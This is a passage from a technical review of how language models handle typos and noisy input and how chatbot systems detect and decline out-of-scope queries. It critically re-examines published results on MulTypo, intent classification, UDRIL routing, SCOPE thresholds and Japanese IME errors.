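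On sentence inference, English had the largest drop, or tied for it, in all nine models, which is the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. One possible reason is that typos replaced 14% of the words in English and only 9% in Hindi. That can't be the full explanation, because typos replaced 15% of the words in Turkish, and Turkish lost less than English in every model that covered both. The kinds of words affected also differed between languages.

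Zhao and colleagues also ran their own tests with the Wikipedia typos, using Gemma 3 4B. These typos did more damage than MulTypo's in 13 of 15 comparisons, although the paper presents the comparison as support for MulTypo's realism. With 10% typos, the extra loss was half a point or less on maths and translation, 3.5 points on reading comprehension and 5.6 on exam questions. With 70% typos, the maths score was 16.4 for Wikipedia's errors and 38.8 for MulTypo's.

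The Wikipedia collection probably overstates the damage from typing errors. An editor who changes one letter may be changing the tense or meaning rather than correcting a typo, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs consist of two different words. MulTypo may understate the damage. Its rules leave number words intact and aren't designed to produce typos that form other real words, which writers probably miss more often because spell checkers don't underline them. The effect of real typing errors probably lies between the two sets of results.

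### Imperfect English in the instruction

Users also make mistakes in the instructions in a query. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *How Important is ‘Perfect’ English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added errors to translation instructions but left the language names and the text to translate unchanged. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models on three language pairs.

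The errors were simulated, based partly on patterns documented among native speakers and learners of English. They included common misspellings, phonetic guesses such as "Tranzlate thees", simplified phrasing and casual wording. For comparison, another program changed letters at random.

Schmidtová and colleagues then measured how closely translation quality followed the similarity between the altered and original instructions. The correlation was 0.77 for random letter changes, 0.75 for phonetic misspellings, 0.49 for common misspellings and typos, and 0.18 for simplified phrasing. They conclude that spelling errors matter more than awkward English, and that models tolerate realistic errors better than random ones. However, a correlation measures how consistently quality falls as errors increase, not how far it falls.

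As errors increased, many scores fell because models more often answered in the wrong language or added text such as an introduction, which the automatic scoring penalised, rather than because the translations were worse. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose lower scores more often reflected worse translations. Some models produced valid translations even when random changes had made the instruction unreadable to people, probably because the language names and the source text were enough to identify the task.

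Differences in wording between correctly spelled instructions affected quality more than most realistic typing errors did, and shorter instructions tended to be more resilient. A company building a translation tool can avoid much of this problem by writing a short instruction itself and letting users supply only the text, but this doesn't protect people who type their own instructions into a chatbot.

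### Forty-one models on short requests

Short requests give a model less context to work with. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* measured the effect of four alterations to 500 voice-assistant requests, which averaged about seven words. The models had to choose among 60 intents without worked examples. The results below cover the 28 of the 41 models that got more than 30% right on the original requests.

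| Alteration | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lower case throughout | No change in any model |
| Punctuation removed | Average gain of 0.2 points |
| Neighbouring words swapped | Average loss of 2.2 points, at most 6.4 |
| Typos | Losses from 1.3 to 25.9 points |

An effect of exactly zero in all 28 models is suspicious. The requests were probably already in lower case, as transcripts of speech often are, so the alteration would have changed nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence that capital letters don't matter.

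Typos did by far the most damage, though the amount varied widely between models. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.9 points, for example, and that of Qwen2-7B lost 11.7. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 lost the most, 25.9 points. Part of that loss may come from the limit of 20 output tokens, which can cut off a reasoning model before it answers. A smaller model of the same type scored zero on the original requests for that reason. If typos made the larger model reason for longer, some of its lost points would come from unfinished answers.

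Typos mostly caused much larger losses here than Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found for intent classification, even though both tests used short requests. Their models had been trained on the task and had to separate only seven intents. The models in this test had no training examples, and losing one word could blur the difference between closely related intents, such as playing music and asking about it.

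### Correcting the spelling first

A service can run a spelling corrector on each query before the model receives it. The corrector changes "retrun" to "return", so the model gets a single familiar token. This works best for errors that do not form a real word, because those are easiest to find.

The main risk of automatic spelling correction is that it changes names. A corrector whose vocabulary lacks the shoe brand Asics might change "Can I return my Asics?" to "Can I return my basics?" The customer made no mistake, but the model receives the wrong word with no sign that anything has changed.

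Automatic correction can add more errors than it removes when typos are rare. Suppose a corrector fixes 90% of mistyped words but also changes 1% of correct ones. In 1,000 words with 20 typos, it fixes 18 and spoils about 10 correct words, cutting the wrong words from 20 to about 12. With only 10 typos, it fixes 9 and still spoils about 10, leaving about 11 wrong words instead of 10. The new errors are also likely to be worse, because they are real words and many replace names.

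A shop can reduce the risk by giving the corrector a list of its brands and products and setting it to leave numbers unchanged. It could also send the model both the original and the corrected text, so the model can use the rest of the query to choose between them. Zhao and colleagues didn't test spelling correction, and the numbers above are invented, so a service would need to measure both kinds of error on its own queries.

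### Adding typos to the training data

If models handle typing errors better when their training data contained similar ones, training them on mistyped text should help. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues think exposure to such errors is one reason mT5 did well, since it was trained on far more web text than the other models they tested. But BLOOM and Falcon did worse than the small BERT-type models despite being trained on more text, so the amount of text can't fully explain the results.

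*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested how deliberately added typos affect model performance. It used GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French. At all three noise levels (20%, 30% and 40%), the typos affected about a tenth of the words in the input text, and none were added to the correct answers.

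Of the 27 scores from models trained with typos, 12 were higher than the score after clean training and 15 were lower, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's discussion that typos mostly improved performance. Most of the differences were small. Question answering improved in six of nine cases, while sentiment judgements got slightly worse in seven of nine. The largest gain, from 35.5 to 44.0 for GPT-2 on question answering, may be a fluke, because it appeared only at the highest noise level, after small losses at the two lower ones.

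All of these scores come from clean test questions. They show that a developer can usually add mistyped inputs without losing much accuracy on clean text, but not that doing so helps a model handle typos. The closest evidence that it does is the Bangla study described earlier, which used faulty speech transcripts instead of typos.

Errors in the answers, by contrast, can greatly reduce accuracy. Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the sentiment labels were wrong. A developer who adds typos to training examples should therefore put them only in the questions, or the model may learn from wrong answers.

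### Examples in the prompt and reasoning before answering

Adding worked examples to the prompt is easier than training the model further, but the examples don't seem to help with typos. Zhao and colleagues tried zero, one, three and five examples. Using up to three raised the scores of Gemma and Qwen, but the gap between clean and mistyped questions stayed about the same.

Reasoning before answering can help a model identify a misspelling and infer the intended meaning. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice tests, using typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, correcting about 2.4 wrong answers for every right answer it made wrong, but it helped little on maths and on questions about common misconceptions.

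It improved robustness much less. The average drop from the three kinds of noise shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Romanou and colleagues call this a 17% reduction, but 0.41 points is 15% of the original drop. Noise also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5. Even careful reasoning can lead to a wrong answer if the model misread a word in the question.

More reasoning can even accompany larger losses, as in the GPT-5.4 results described earlier. Zhao and colleagues told models to think step by step in their maths prompts, but typos still lowered the scores considerably. The models had only 200 tokens to answer, so some may have run out of space.

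A more direct approach would be to have the model correct the question's spelling before answering it. Unlike a simple spelling corrector, the model could use the whole question to work out whether the customer meant "return" or "rerun". It could still change an unfamiliar name, so the service would need to keep names and order numbers as the customer typed them.

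## Which models decline out-of-distribution queries, and at what cost

The simplest way to make a system decline the blister question is to include a refusal option in the prompt. The operator lists the supported tasks, adds an option such as "none of these", and asks the model to choose one. This works with any model that follows instructions, including one behind an API, and the operator can change the supported tasks by editing the list.

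Another way is a confidence threshold. A classifier gives each label a raw score z, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

- Probability of label i = e^(z_i) ÷ sum of e^(z_j) over all labels

The system rejects a query if the highest probability is too low. The weakness of this method is that the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a classifier gives returns, deliveries and payments the scores 9, 2 and 1 for one query, and 3, −4 and −5 for another. Both queries get a 99.9% probability of being about returns, although every score for the second query is six lower. An energy score keeps that information:

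- Energy score = log of the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels

The energy score is about 9 for one query and 3 for the other, so a threshold of 5 would reject only the second. Some APIs return probabilities for the most likely words in a reply, but calculating the energy score usually requires access to the model itself.

A detector can also use the model's hidden states to reject a query before the model generates a response. This requires the model's weights, which most APIs withhold, but a company that uses a proprietary model can still screen queries with a small open-weight model first. Withheld weights therefore limit research into a proprietary model's own rejections more than they limit what a service can reject.

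### GPT-3 and Flan-T5

In *Exploring Zero and Few-shot Techniques for Intent Classification*, Parikh, Tumbade and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of a proprietary model, OpenAI's GPT-3, and a downloadable one, Google's Flan-T5-XXL. They gave both models queries of the kind employees and customers send to a company's chatbot. The prompt described the supported intents and included "none of the above" as an option. One version listed every intent, and another listed only the five most similar to the query.

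| Test set | Intents listed | Out-of-scope recall, Flan-T5 → GPT-3 | Accuracy on valid queries, Flan-T5 → GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 intents | All | 48% → 67% | 86.5% → 89.3% |
| 9 intents | Five | 43% → 97% | 86.5% → 84.6% |
| 13 intents | All | 70% → 67% | 69.0% → 61.3% |
| 13 intents | Five | 65% → 87% | 69.7% → 60.6% |

GPT-3 had higher recall in three of the four comparisons, but it was about 16 times as large. The scoring may also have raised its recall, because Parikh and colleagues counted any reply that named no listed intent as a rejection, even if the reply was just off topic. On the set with 13 intents, GPT-3 was 8 to 9 points less accurate on valid queries. Some of those errors may be false rejections, which the researchers did not report separately.

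Listing only five intents raised GPT-3's recall by 20 to 30 points. However, the program that chose the five included the right intent only a little more than 85% of the time. When it left that intent out, "none of the above" was the logical reply to a valid query.

In the same year, *DecodingTrust* found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at declining questions about events beyond its knowledge. Both are OpenAI models, so this is evidence that declining improved between generations, but not that proprietary models are better at it than open-source ones.

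### Claude on CLINC150

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (August 2026) measured both rejection and robustness to noise. It prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, with CLINC150's 150 intents and an out-of-scope option, but no worked examples. RoBERTa and the word-count classifier learned from 15,250 labelled queries, some of them out of scope.

| System | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 | Accuracy on valid queries | Valid queries rejected |
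|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6% | 85.0 | 89.2% | about 3.5% |
| RoBERTa | 58.1% | 73.0 | 96.0% | about 0.2% |
| Word counts | 36.4% | 51.7 | 90.7% | about 1.0% |

The last column is calculated from the published scores. The test has 1,000 out-of-scope queries and 4,500 valid ones. With a recall of 85.6% and an F1 of 85.0, Claude's precision must be about 84.4%, so it rejected about 1,014 queries, of which 856 were out of scope and about 158 were valid.

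Claude caught 275 more out-of-scope queries than RoBERTa but handled about 306 fewer valid queries correctly. It wrongly rejected about 147 more valid queries and also gave more of them the wrong intent. Over all 5,500 queries, the two systems are statistically tied, with 88.5% correct for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa. Claude is the better choice only if answering an unsupported query does more harm than mishandling a valid one.

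RoBERTa rejected almost no valid queries, so its recall might have been higher if it had been set to reject more readily. Comparing recall with RoBERTa set to reject 3.5% of valid queries, the same share as Claude, would show how much better Claude is at telling valid queries from out-of-distribution ones.

Claude has a clearer advantage when the supported tasks change. A RoBERTa trained on 75 of the intents got none of the other 75 right, because it had no labels for them. Claude scored about 94% on each half when the prompt listed that half's intents. But its median reply time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and Claude cost about 25 cents per thousand queries.

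For the noise test, a speech program read 120 requests aloud, and OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the recordings with white noise added. At the loudest setting, Whisper got 28.9% of the words wrong. Compared with clean speech, Claude's accuracy fell by 5.8 points and the word-count classifier's by 12.5. The study did not run RoBERTa on these transcripts. It reports only overall accuracy, so some of Claude's errors on noisy requests could be false rejections. Transcription errors also differ from typing errors, because a speech recogniser mostly produces wrong words that are spelled correctly.

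Claude did better than the small classifiers on both abilities, but that is not evidence that proprietary models do better than open ones, because an open-weight language model given the same list of intents might have done just as well.

### Mixtral, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025), in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, tested three open-weight models on conversations between several people. The models were Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). One dataset has dialogue from television shows and 30 intents, and the other has conversations with a hospital receptionist robot and 8 intents. All three models had an out-of-scope option and no worked examples.

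For the television dialogue, the paper also gives scores for ChatGPT, apparently taken from the earlier paper that introduced the dataset.

| Model | Out-of-scope F1 | Accuracy on valid utterances |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B (open-weight) | 38.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (open-weight) | 35.1 | 41.2% |
| ChatGPT (proprietary) | 21.2 | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 70B (open-weight) | 11.6 | 36.7% |

ChatGPT ranks between the open models on rejection, and DeepSeek-R1 beats it on both measures. This is a fairer comparison of proprietary and open models than the one with RoBERTa, but ChatGPT is older than DeepSeek-R1 and may have had a different prompt. The task is hard, partly because the intents overlap. People given ten examples of each intent reached an F1 of only 62.8.

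BERT, a small, older language model that Castillo-López and colleagues fine-tuned on ten examples per intent, had one of the highest F1 scores on this dataset. It scored 49.4 on out-of-scope utterances but got only 10.5% of the valid ones right.

The hospital results show how this can happen. The published percentages all fit a test of 160 utterances, of which 133 were valid and 27 out of scope, so it is possible to work out the counts behind them:

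| Model | Out-of-scope F1 | Out-of-scope utterances rejected | Valid utterances rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 40.7 | 23 of 27 | 63 of 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 35.9 | 7 of 27 | 5 of 133 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 17.7 | 3 of 27 | 4 of 133 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 | 1 of 27 | 4 of 133 |

BERT has the best F1 in this comparison but would be the worst choice for a hospital, because it rejected almost half of the valid utterances. A system that rejected all 160 utterances would get an F1 of 28.9, well above the scores of Mixtral and Llama 3. The three large models, by contrast, seldom rejected a valid utterance but failed to reject most of the unsupported ones.

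Castillo-López and colleagues then combined the two approaches. BERT handled the utterances it could classify with high confidence and passed the rest to a large model, along with a shortened list of the most likely intents. With Mixtral, the number of out-of-scope utterances rejected rose from 3 to 15, but the number of valid ones rejected rose from 4 to 32. With DeepSeek-R1, out-of-scope rejections rose from 7 to 9 and valid rejections fell from 5 to 4. The shorter list seems to have made Mixtral much more likely to reject utterances of either kind, whereas DeepSeek-R1 became slightly better at distinguishing them. With only 27 out-of-scope utterances, however, a change from 7 to 9 could easily be chance.

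Another comparison suggests that size matters more than ownership. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) reprint earlier results on messages to three companies' chatbots. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had an average F1 of 0.745, Mistral Large 0.738 and the small open-weight Mistral-7B 0.566. These scores cover valid and out-of-scope messages together, so they don't measure rejection separately. Mistral has published the weights of only some versions of Mistral Large, and Zaera and colleagues don't specify which version produced the score.

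### Why false rejections have to be counted

Larson and Leach's October 2026 audit of RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories, shows how little recall means on its own. They gave four open-weight models the text of 2,909 documents that fitted none of the categories, such as court filings and sheet music. The prompt allowed the answer "none_of_the_above", but not merely for uncertainty about which of two categories was right.

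The study used three prompts: one with only the category names, one with definitions based on RVL-CDIP's actual contents, and one with general dictionary-style definitions. The table shows the share of documents each model rejected.

| Model | Names only | RVL-CDIP definitions | General definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 8.3% | 20.1% |
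| gpt-oss-20b | 37.2% | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.2% | 50.7% | 64.2% |

All four models are open-weight, and their rejection rates range from 3% to 64%, so whether a model is open predicts almost nothing about how readily it rejects. Accuracy is no better a predictor. Llama 4 Maverick was the most accurate of the four (87.8% with names only) on a separate set of recent documents that belonged to one of the categories, yet it rejected the fewest documents that fit none of them.

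Larson and Leach note that they did not measure how often the models rejected valid documents with these prompts, so the published results are not enough to conclude that Qwen3 is the best at rejection or that general definitions help. Qwen3 may be good at recognising unsupported documents, or it may reject most valid ones too.

The results here also depend on what counts as a rejection. Mistral 7B often invented a label such as "legal_document" instead of choosing the option it had for rejecting a query. Larson and Leach counted these invented labels as rejections, and they make up more than half of Mistral's total. A service would need extra code to recognise them.

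The audit's tests of confidence thresholds do account for false rejection. Larson and Leach tested thirteen classifiers trained on RVL-CDIP, using the highest probability and the energy score as confidence scores. With the threshold set to reject 5% of valid recent documents, even the best classifier rejected only 40.5% of the unsupported ones.

These classifiers had looked much better when the valid documents came from RVL-CDIP itself, which consists of old scans. With the highest probability as the confidence score, five classifiers that read the page as an image had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89 on old scans. Their AUROCs fell to between 0.60 and 0.66 when the valid documents were recent, like the unsupported ones. The image classifiers had probably learned what an old scan looks like, so they gave high probabilities to anything that resembled one. BERT reads only the text, and its AUROC barely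 changed (0.86 to 0.84).

The same could happen with typed queries. If a shop develops its detector on neatly typed valid queries, the detector may partly learn to recognise neat typing, and a test with equally neat queries won't reveal this. The valid queries in a rejection test should therefore include mistyped ones.

### Sending uncertain queries to a larger model

Instead of rejecting every query that looks unusual, a system can ask a better model to look at it. Zaera and colleagues built such a system, called UDRIL, for a company whose chatbot handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. It works as follows:

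1. DistilBERT, a small and fast classifier, ranks the supported intents. It has no out-of-scope label.
2. A clustering program tries to rebuild DistilBERT's internal representation of the query from typical training queries. The size of the error is the query's uncertainty score.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the system uses DistilBERT's top intent.
4. Otherwise, Llama 3.1 8B reads the query with descriptions of DistilBERT's three likeliest intents. It picks one of them or answers that the query is out of scope.

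Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama for the last step without any real out-of-scope queries. They took five valid queries per intent and made two training examples from each. In one, the options were DistilBERT's three candidates and the answer was the right intent. In the other, the options were three wrong intents chosen at random and the answer was "out of scope". For example, Llama would learn to classify "Can I return these shoes?" as a return when that was an option, and to reject it when the only options were payments, deliveries and opening hours.

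On the company's own data, with every query going to Llama, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3% to 69.8% and accuracy on valid queries from 76.8% to 85.6%. But out-of-scope precision stayed at about 51%, so about half the queries that Llama rejected were valid. On three public datasets, accuracy on valid queries fell after training, by 0.2, 6.3 and 5.2 points.

The next table compares UDRIL at the setting that sends many queries to Llama with an earlier two-step method based on Mistral-7B.

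| Chatbot | Valid accuracy, UDRIL | Out-of-scope recall, UDRIL | Valid accuracy, two-step | Out-of-scope recall, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 75.9% | 84.0% | 76.7% | 71.5% |
| Fitness supplements | 83.0% | 74.4% | 73.6% | 78.2% |
| Online gaming | 55.7% | 74.8% | 41.1% | 95.0% |

UDRIL has the higher overall F1 for the two shops, and the two-step method has the higher F1 for the gaming chatbot. Zaera and colleagues attribute the gaming result to the mix of messages, about 68% of which were out of scope. With that mix, the two-step method handles about 78% of all messages correctly and UDRIL 69%. If only 10% were out of scope and accuracy on each type of message stayed the same, the two-step method would handle 46% correctly and UDRIL 58%. Operators therefore need a rough estimate of how many of their queries are out of scope before choosing a method.

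The routing threshold also limits recall, because DistilBERT can't reject messages itself. For the supplements shop, between 70% and 96% of the out-of-scope messages reached Llama, depending on the threshold. The average F1 on the public datasets rose from 0.722 with the least routing to 0.761 with a lot of routing, then fell slightly to 0.757 when every message went to Llama.

Routing unusual queries to Llama should serve customers who make typos better than rejecting those queries outright. If "retrun" makes a query look unusual, the customer waits a little longer for Llama to process it but doesn't automatically get a refusal. However, the typo could also push returns out of DistilBERT's three most likely intents, in which case Llama's best available answer is that the query is out of scope. Zaera and colleagues did not test added typos, although the messages they used came from real chatbot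 users, who presumably made some.

This method doesn't need the large model's weights either, because the uncertainty score comes from DistilBERT. A company could send the uncertain queries to a proprietary model, although it would lose the benefit of fine-tuning unless the developer offers it.

### Limiting false rejections with SCOPE

SCOPE, the method of Li and colleagues, reads a model's hidden states and sets a limit on false rejections in advance. It needs valid queries and a sample of unsupported ones to learn from:

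1. Run both kinds of query through the model and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
2. At each layer, fit a simple formula that gives unsupported queries a higher score: score = σ(w · z + b). Here z is the hidden state, w and b are fitted numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the layer whose scores best separate the same valid queries from a fresh set of unsupported ones, judged by AUROC.
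4. Score a further set of valid queries and set the threshold so that about 5% of them are above it.
5. Reject any new query whose score is above the threshold, before the model generates a reply.

On Llama 2 7B, this did far better than standard detectors. For the banking and travel queries in CLINC150, it could catch 95% of unsupported queries without rejecting any valid ones, whereas a threshold on the highest probability rejected at least 41% of valid queries. On Banking77, a dataset of similar requests to a bank, it rejected 18% of valid queries while catching 95% of unsupported ones, and the standard detectors rejected between 83% and almost all of the valid queries.

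The comparison favours SCOPE because its formula, unlike the standard detectors, learns from examples of unsupported queries. Its results get worse when new unsupported queries differ from those examples. In one test, Li and colleagues fitted the formula on one set of unrelated questions and tried it on sentence pairs from another task. With the threshold set for valid queries, it rejected only 40% of the pairs. In another test, on Banking77 with a fixed division into supported and unsupported intents, it rejected 4% of the unsupported queries, and its AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. SCOPE probably did well in the other Banking77 test because the test queries more closely matched the ones used for fitting. A service can't collect examples of everything its users might ask, so the weaker results may be more realistic.

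The limit on false rejections follows from how the scores rank. Suppose the shop scores 99 valid queries and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest score. If the next valid query comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it falls in the top five, so the chance of a false rejection is 5%. The paper's bound is slightly looser, at 6% for a sample of this size.

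The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new query could swap places with any query in the sample without changing the probabilities. It requires no assumptions about the model or the distribution of the scores, and it does not establish how many unsupported queries the system will catch.

### Whether typos would break the guarantee

The guarantee fails if customers' queries contain typos and the sample doesn't. Suppose 15% of the shop's valid queries contain typos, and the gate rejects 5% of clean queries and 30% of mistyped ones. The overall false-rejection rate is then 8.75%, not 5%.

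Li and colleagues had a language model reword 500 valid Banking77 queries without changing what the customer wanted. This is similar to a test with typos, which they did not report in their main results. They then compared several ways of scoring the same hidden states, each with a threshold that rejected about 5% of ordinary valid inputs.

| Scoring method | Unsupported intents rejected | Reworded valid queries rejected |
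|---|---|---|
| SCOPE's fitted formula | 4% | 13% |
| Distance from the nearest valid queries | 9% | 73% |
| Distance from the average valid query (Mahalanobis) | 18% | 100% |

Every method rejected more reworded valid queries than unsupported ones. The Mahalanobis method, which adjusts the distance for how much valid queries usually vary in each direction, rejected all the reworded queries. These detectors measured how unfamiliar the wording was, not whether the bank supported the request. Typos also change the wording without changing the request, so they could well cause similar false rejections, though the size of the effect might be quite different.

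In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) found that simple statistics of a model's internal activity were generally more stable than trained classifiers when someone reworded a prompt to mislead them. This stability may not carry over to rejection gates, because their methods sort prompts into known categories, such as maths and code, by finding the closest match. If rewording moves a prompt away from every category by a similar amount, the closest one stays the same. A rejection gate uses only the distance from valid queries, so the same movement can push a valid query over the threshold.

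Adding mistyped queries to the sample, in the proportion customers send them, restores the guarantee, but only on average. The gate in the shop example could then reject 2% of clean queries and 22% of mistyped ones, which is still 5% overall. Customers who often mistype, perhaps because they have dyslexia or are writing in a second language, would get most of the refusals.

To protect both groups, the shop could calculate one threshold from clean valid queries and another from mistyped valid queries, and use the higher one. Each group would then have its own limit of about 5%. This would lower recall, because more unsupported queries would fall below the higher threshold. The shop could use MulTypo to create the mistyped sample, but the limit would then apply only to errors like MulTypo's.

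SCOPE also includes an alarm that watches for a rise in rejections. It starts at 1 and changes after every query:

- After a rejection, multiply by p ÷ ε
- After an acceptance, multiply by (1 − p) ÷ (1 − ε)

Here ε is the highest expected rate of false rejections, and p is a higher rate that the operator chooses in advance. With ε at 6% and p at 50%, each rejection multiplies the total by about 8.3 and each acceptance by about 0.53. Two rejections in the first three queries bring the total to about 37. If the true rejection rate never exceeds ε, the chance that the total reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the operator watches.

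The alarm doesn't show what caused the rise, though. A wave of medical questions would set it off, but so could a new phone app whose small keyboard led customers to mistype more of their return requests. The operator would have to read some of the rejected queries to find the cause and, if it was typos, collect a new sample of valid queries.

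## What tests of language-tuned models show

Tests in Japanese, Yorùbá and Arabic each cover part of the proposed trade-off between noise robustness and rejection. The Japanese work comes closest to testing the noise robustness part, because it compares one open-weight model with two Japanese-tuned versions of it.

### Japanese typing errors

People usually type Japanese by spelling words in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor (IME) converts into Japanese characters. A typo can therefore garble more text than it would in English. Someone who means to type "sanka" (participation) but types "sanak" gets two unrelated characters and a stray "k".

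Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on five kinds of error:

- Swapped keys: "sanka" becomes "sanak", and the IME converts the result.
- Wrong key: a different vowel replaces a vowel, or a different consonant replaces a consonant, so "tango" (word) becomes "hango".
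- Wrong homophone: the writer presses the right keys, but the IME picks another word with the same sound. "Sanka" can also mean oxidation.
- Wrong input mode: the writer types an English word such as "minecraft" with the IME still on and gets a mixture of Japanese characters and Latin letters.
- Full-width characters: Latin letters and digits appear in the wide form that Japanese fonts include.

The 384 multiple-choice questions came in equal numbers from JMMLU (exam subjects), JCommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and JamC-QA (Japanese culture). The errors affected about a tenth of the eligible characters or words in each question. The answer options and the five worked examples in the prompt were not altered.

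Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions, 56.2% with swapped keys and 54.2% with wrong keys. The other three types of error changed accuracy by no more than 0.4 points. Context can partly explain these small changes. In one question about a games console, a wrong homophone turned "currently" into "original sin", but the question was still easy to answer.

Another likely reason is that many questions contained nothing to alter. The homophone program used a fixed list of words, and the programs for input mode and full-width characters changed only Latin letters and digits. Mibayashi and Ohshima say that every question received at least one typo, but that can't be true of a question with no eligible text. With the input-mode error, ten of the 11 models scored within one question of their clean result on the everyday-knowledge questions. These near-zero drops are therefore weak evidence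 that models cope well with the three errors.

By contrast, the measured drop from wrong-key errors may be larger than it would be in actual use. The replacement letter can come from anywhere on the keyboard, even if the two keys are not adjacent, as with "h" and "t". Writers also see the converted text before accepting it and would probably correct much of the gibberish.

### GPT-OSS-20B and its Japanese versions

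The Swallow project tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for Japanese. It released one version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, and another after additional reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good answers. The table shows their accuracy.

| Error | GPT-OSS-20B | Japanese SFT version | Japanese RL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
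| Swapped keys | 64.3% | 73.2% | 64.1% |
| Wrong key | 61.5% | 72.1% | 60.7% |
| Wrong homophone | 71.1% | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| Wrong input mode | 70.1% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| Full-width characters | 70.3% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

Wrong keys lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 9.3 points and the SFT version's by 6.3, so the noise gain was 3.0 points. The drops were 13% of the original's clean score and 8% of the SFT version's. For swapped keys, the noise gain was 1.3 points.

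A gain of 3.0 points is about 12 questions out of 384. If typos only turned right answers wrong and the two models' errors were independent, the gain would be about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual significance threshold of about 2. If typos also corrected some answers by chance, the result would be even less certain.

The RL version shows no clear gain. It lost 9.6 points to wrong keys, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B, and 6.2 to swapped keys, slightly less. Its clean score may be too low, since it did 3.7 points better when the letters and digits were full-width, a change that should not help. One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens for reasoning and answering, which may have cut off some replies. If its real clean accuracy is nearer 74%, it lost about 13 points to wrong keys. A 3.7-point swing from a nearly harmless change is a reason not to trust a noise gain of 3.0 points.

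The separate test results make a somewhat better case for the SFT version. Most of its advantage on clean questions comes from Japanese culture, where it scored 53.1% and GPT-OSS-20B 29.7%. The original model was close to guessing on those questions, so typos could hardly lower its score. On the other two tests, where both models scored above 85% on clean questions, the drops were:

| Error | GPT-OSS-20B | Japanese SFT version | Japanese RL version |
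|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped keys | 11.7 points | 3.9 points | 10.9 points |
| Wrong key | 11.7 points | 7.4 points | 12.5 points |

Tuning may therefore have made the SFT version more robust, and the additional reinforcement learning may have undone the improvement. But this comparison excludes a third of the questions, and the choice to exclude them came after the results were known, which makes a chance finding more likely. The comparison would need to be repeated with new questions.

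The study includes no untuned counterparts for the other Japanese models. For example, Mibayashi and Ohshima tested Swallow-8B but not Llama 3.1 8B, the model it is based on. Compared with Ministral-8B, a general model of the same size, Swallow-8B looks less robust to swapped keys (a loss of 7.0 points versus 1.8) but more robust to wrong keys (6.2 versus 8.0).

Every question had a correct option, so the study can't show whether Japanese tuning affects rejection.

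### Typos in Yorùbá

The case for tuning a model is strongest where general-purpose systems handle a language badly. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions in English and in Yorùbá, a West African language with much less text online. A program altered each character independently, with a probability between 10% and 40%.

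The study used BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, to compare each model's answers to clean questions with its answers to mistyped ones. The model that was best at Yorùbá also rated the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, comprehension and accuracy. Performance fell gradually in English and more sharply in Yorùbá. At the highest noise level, GPT-4o's comprehension in Yorùbá fell by more than 50%, with similar declines for Gemini and Claude.

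These noise levels are much heavier than they sound. If each character has a 10% chance of being altered, about 41% of five-letter words contain an error. At 40%, about 92% do, and even a fluent reader probably couldn't recover many of the sentences. The largest performance losses are therefore poor evidence of how the models handle ordinary typing.

The difference between the two languages is more informative, because the noise levels were the same in both. Limited training text probably explains part of the difference. Yorùbá spelling may explain some of the rest, because accents and dots distinguish many words. "Ọkọ" means husband and "ọkọ̀" means vehicle, so losing one mark can produce another real word.

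All three models are proprietary and none is a Yorùbá-tuned version of another, so the results don't show whether tuning would help. They do show that a proprietary system can be fragile in a language its developer has covered less well, a weakness that tuning might reduce. A developer who tries tuning should also check the model's confidence, since Huang and colleagues found that general instruction tuning made models more confident in Yorùbá without making them more accurate.

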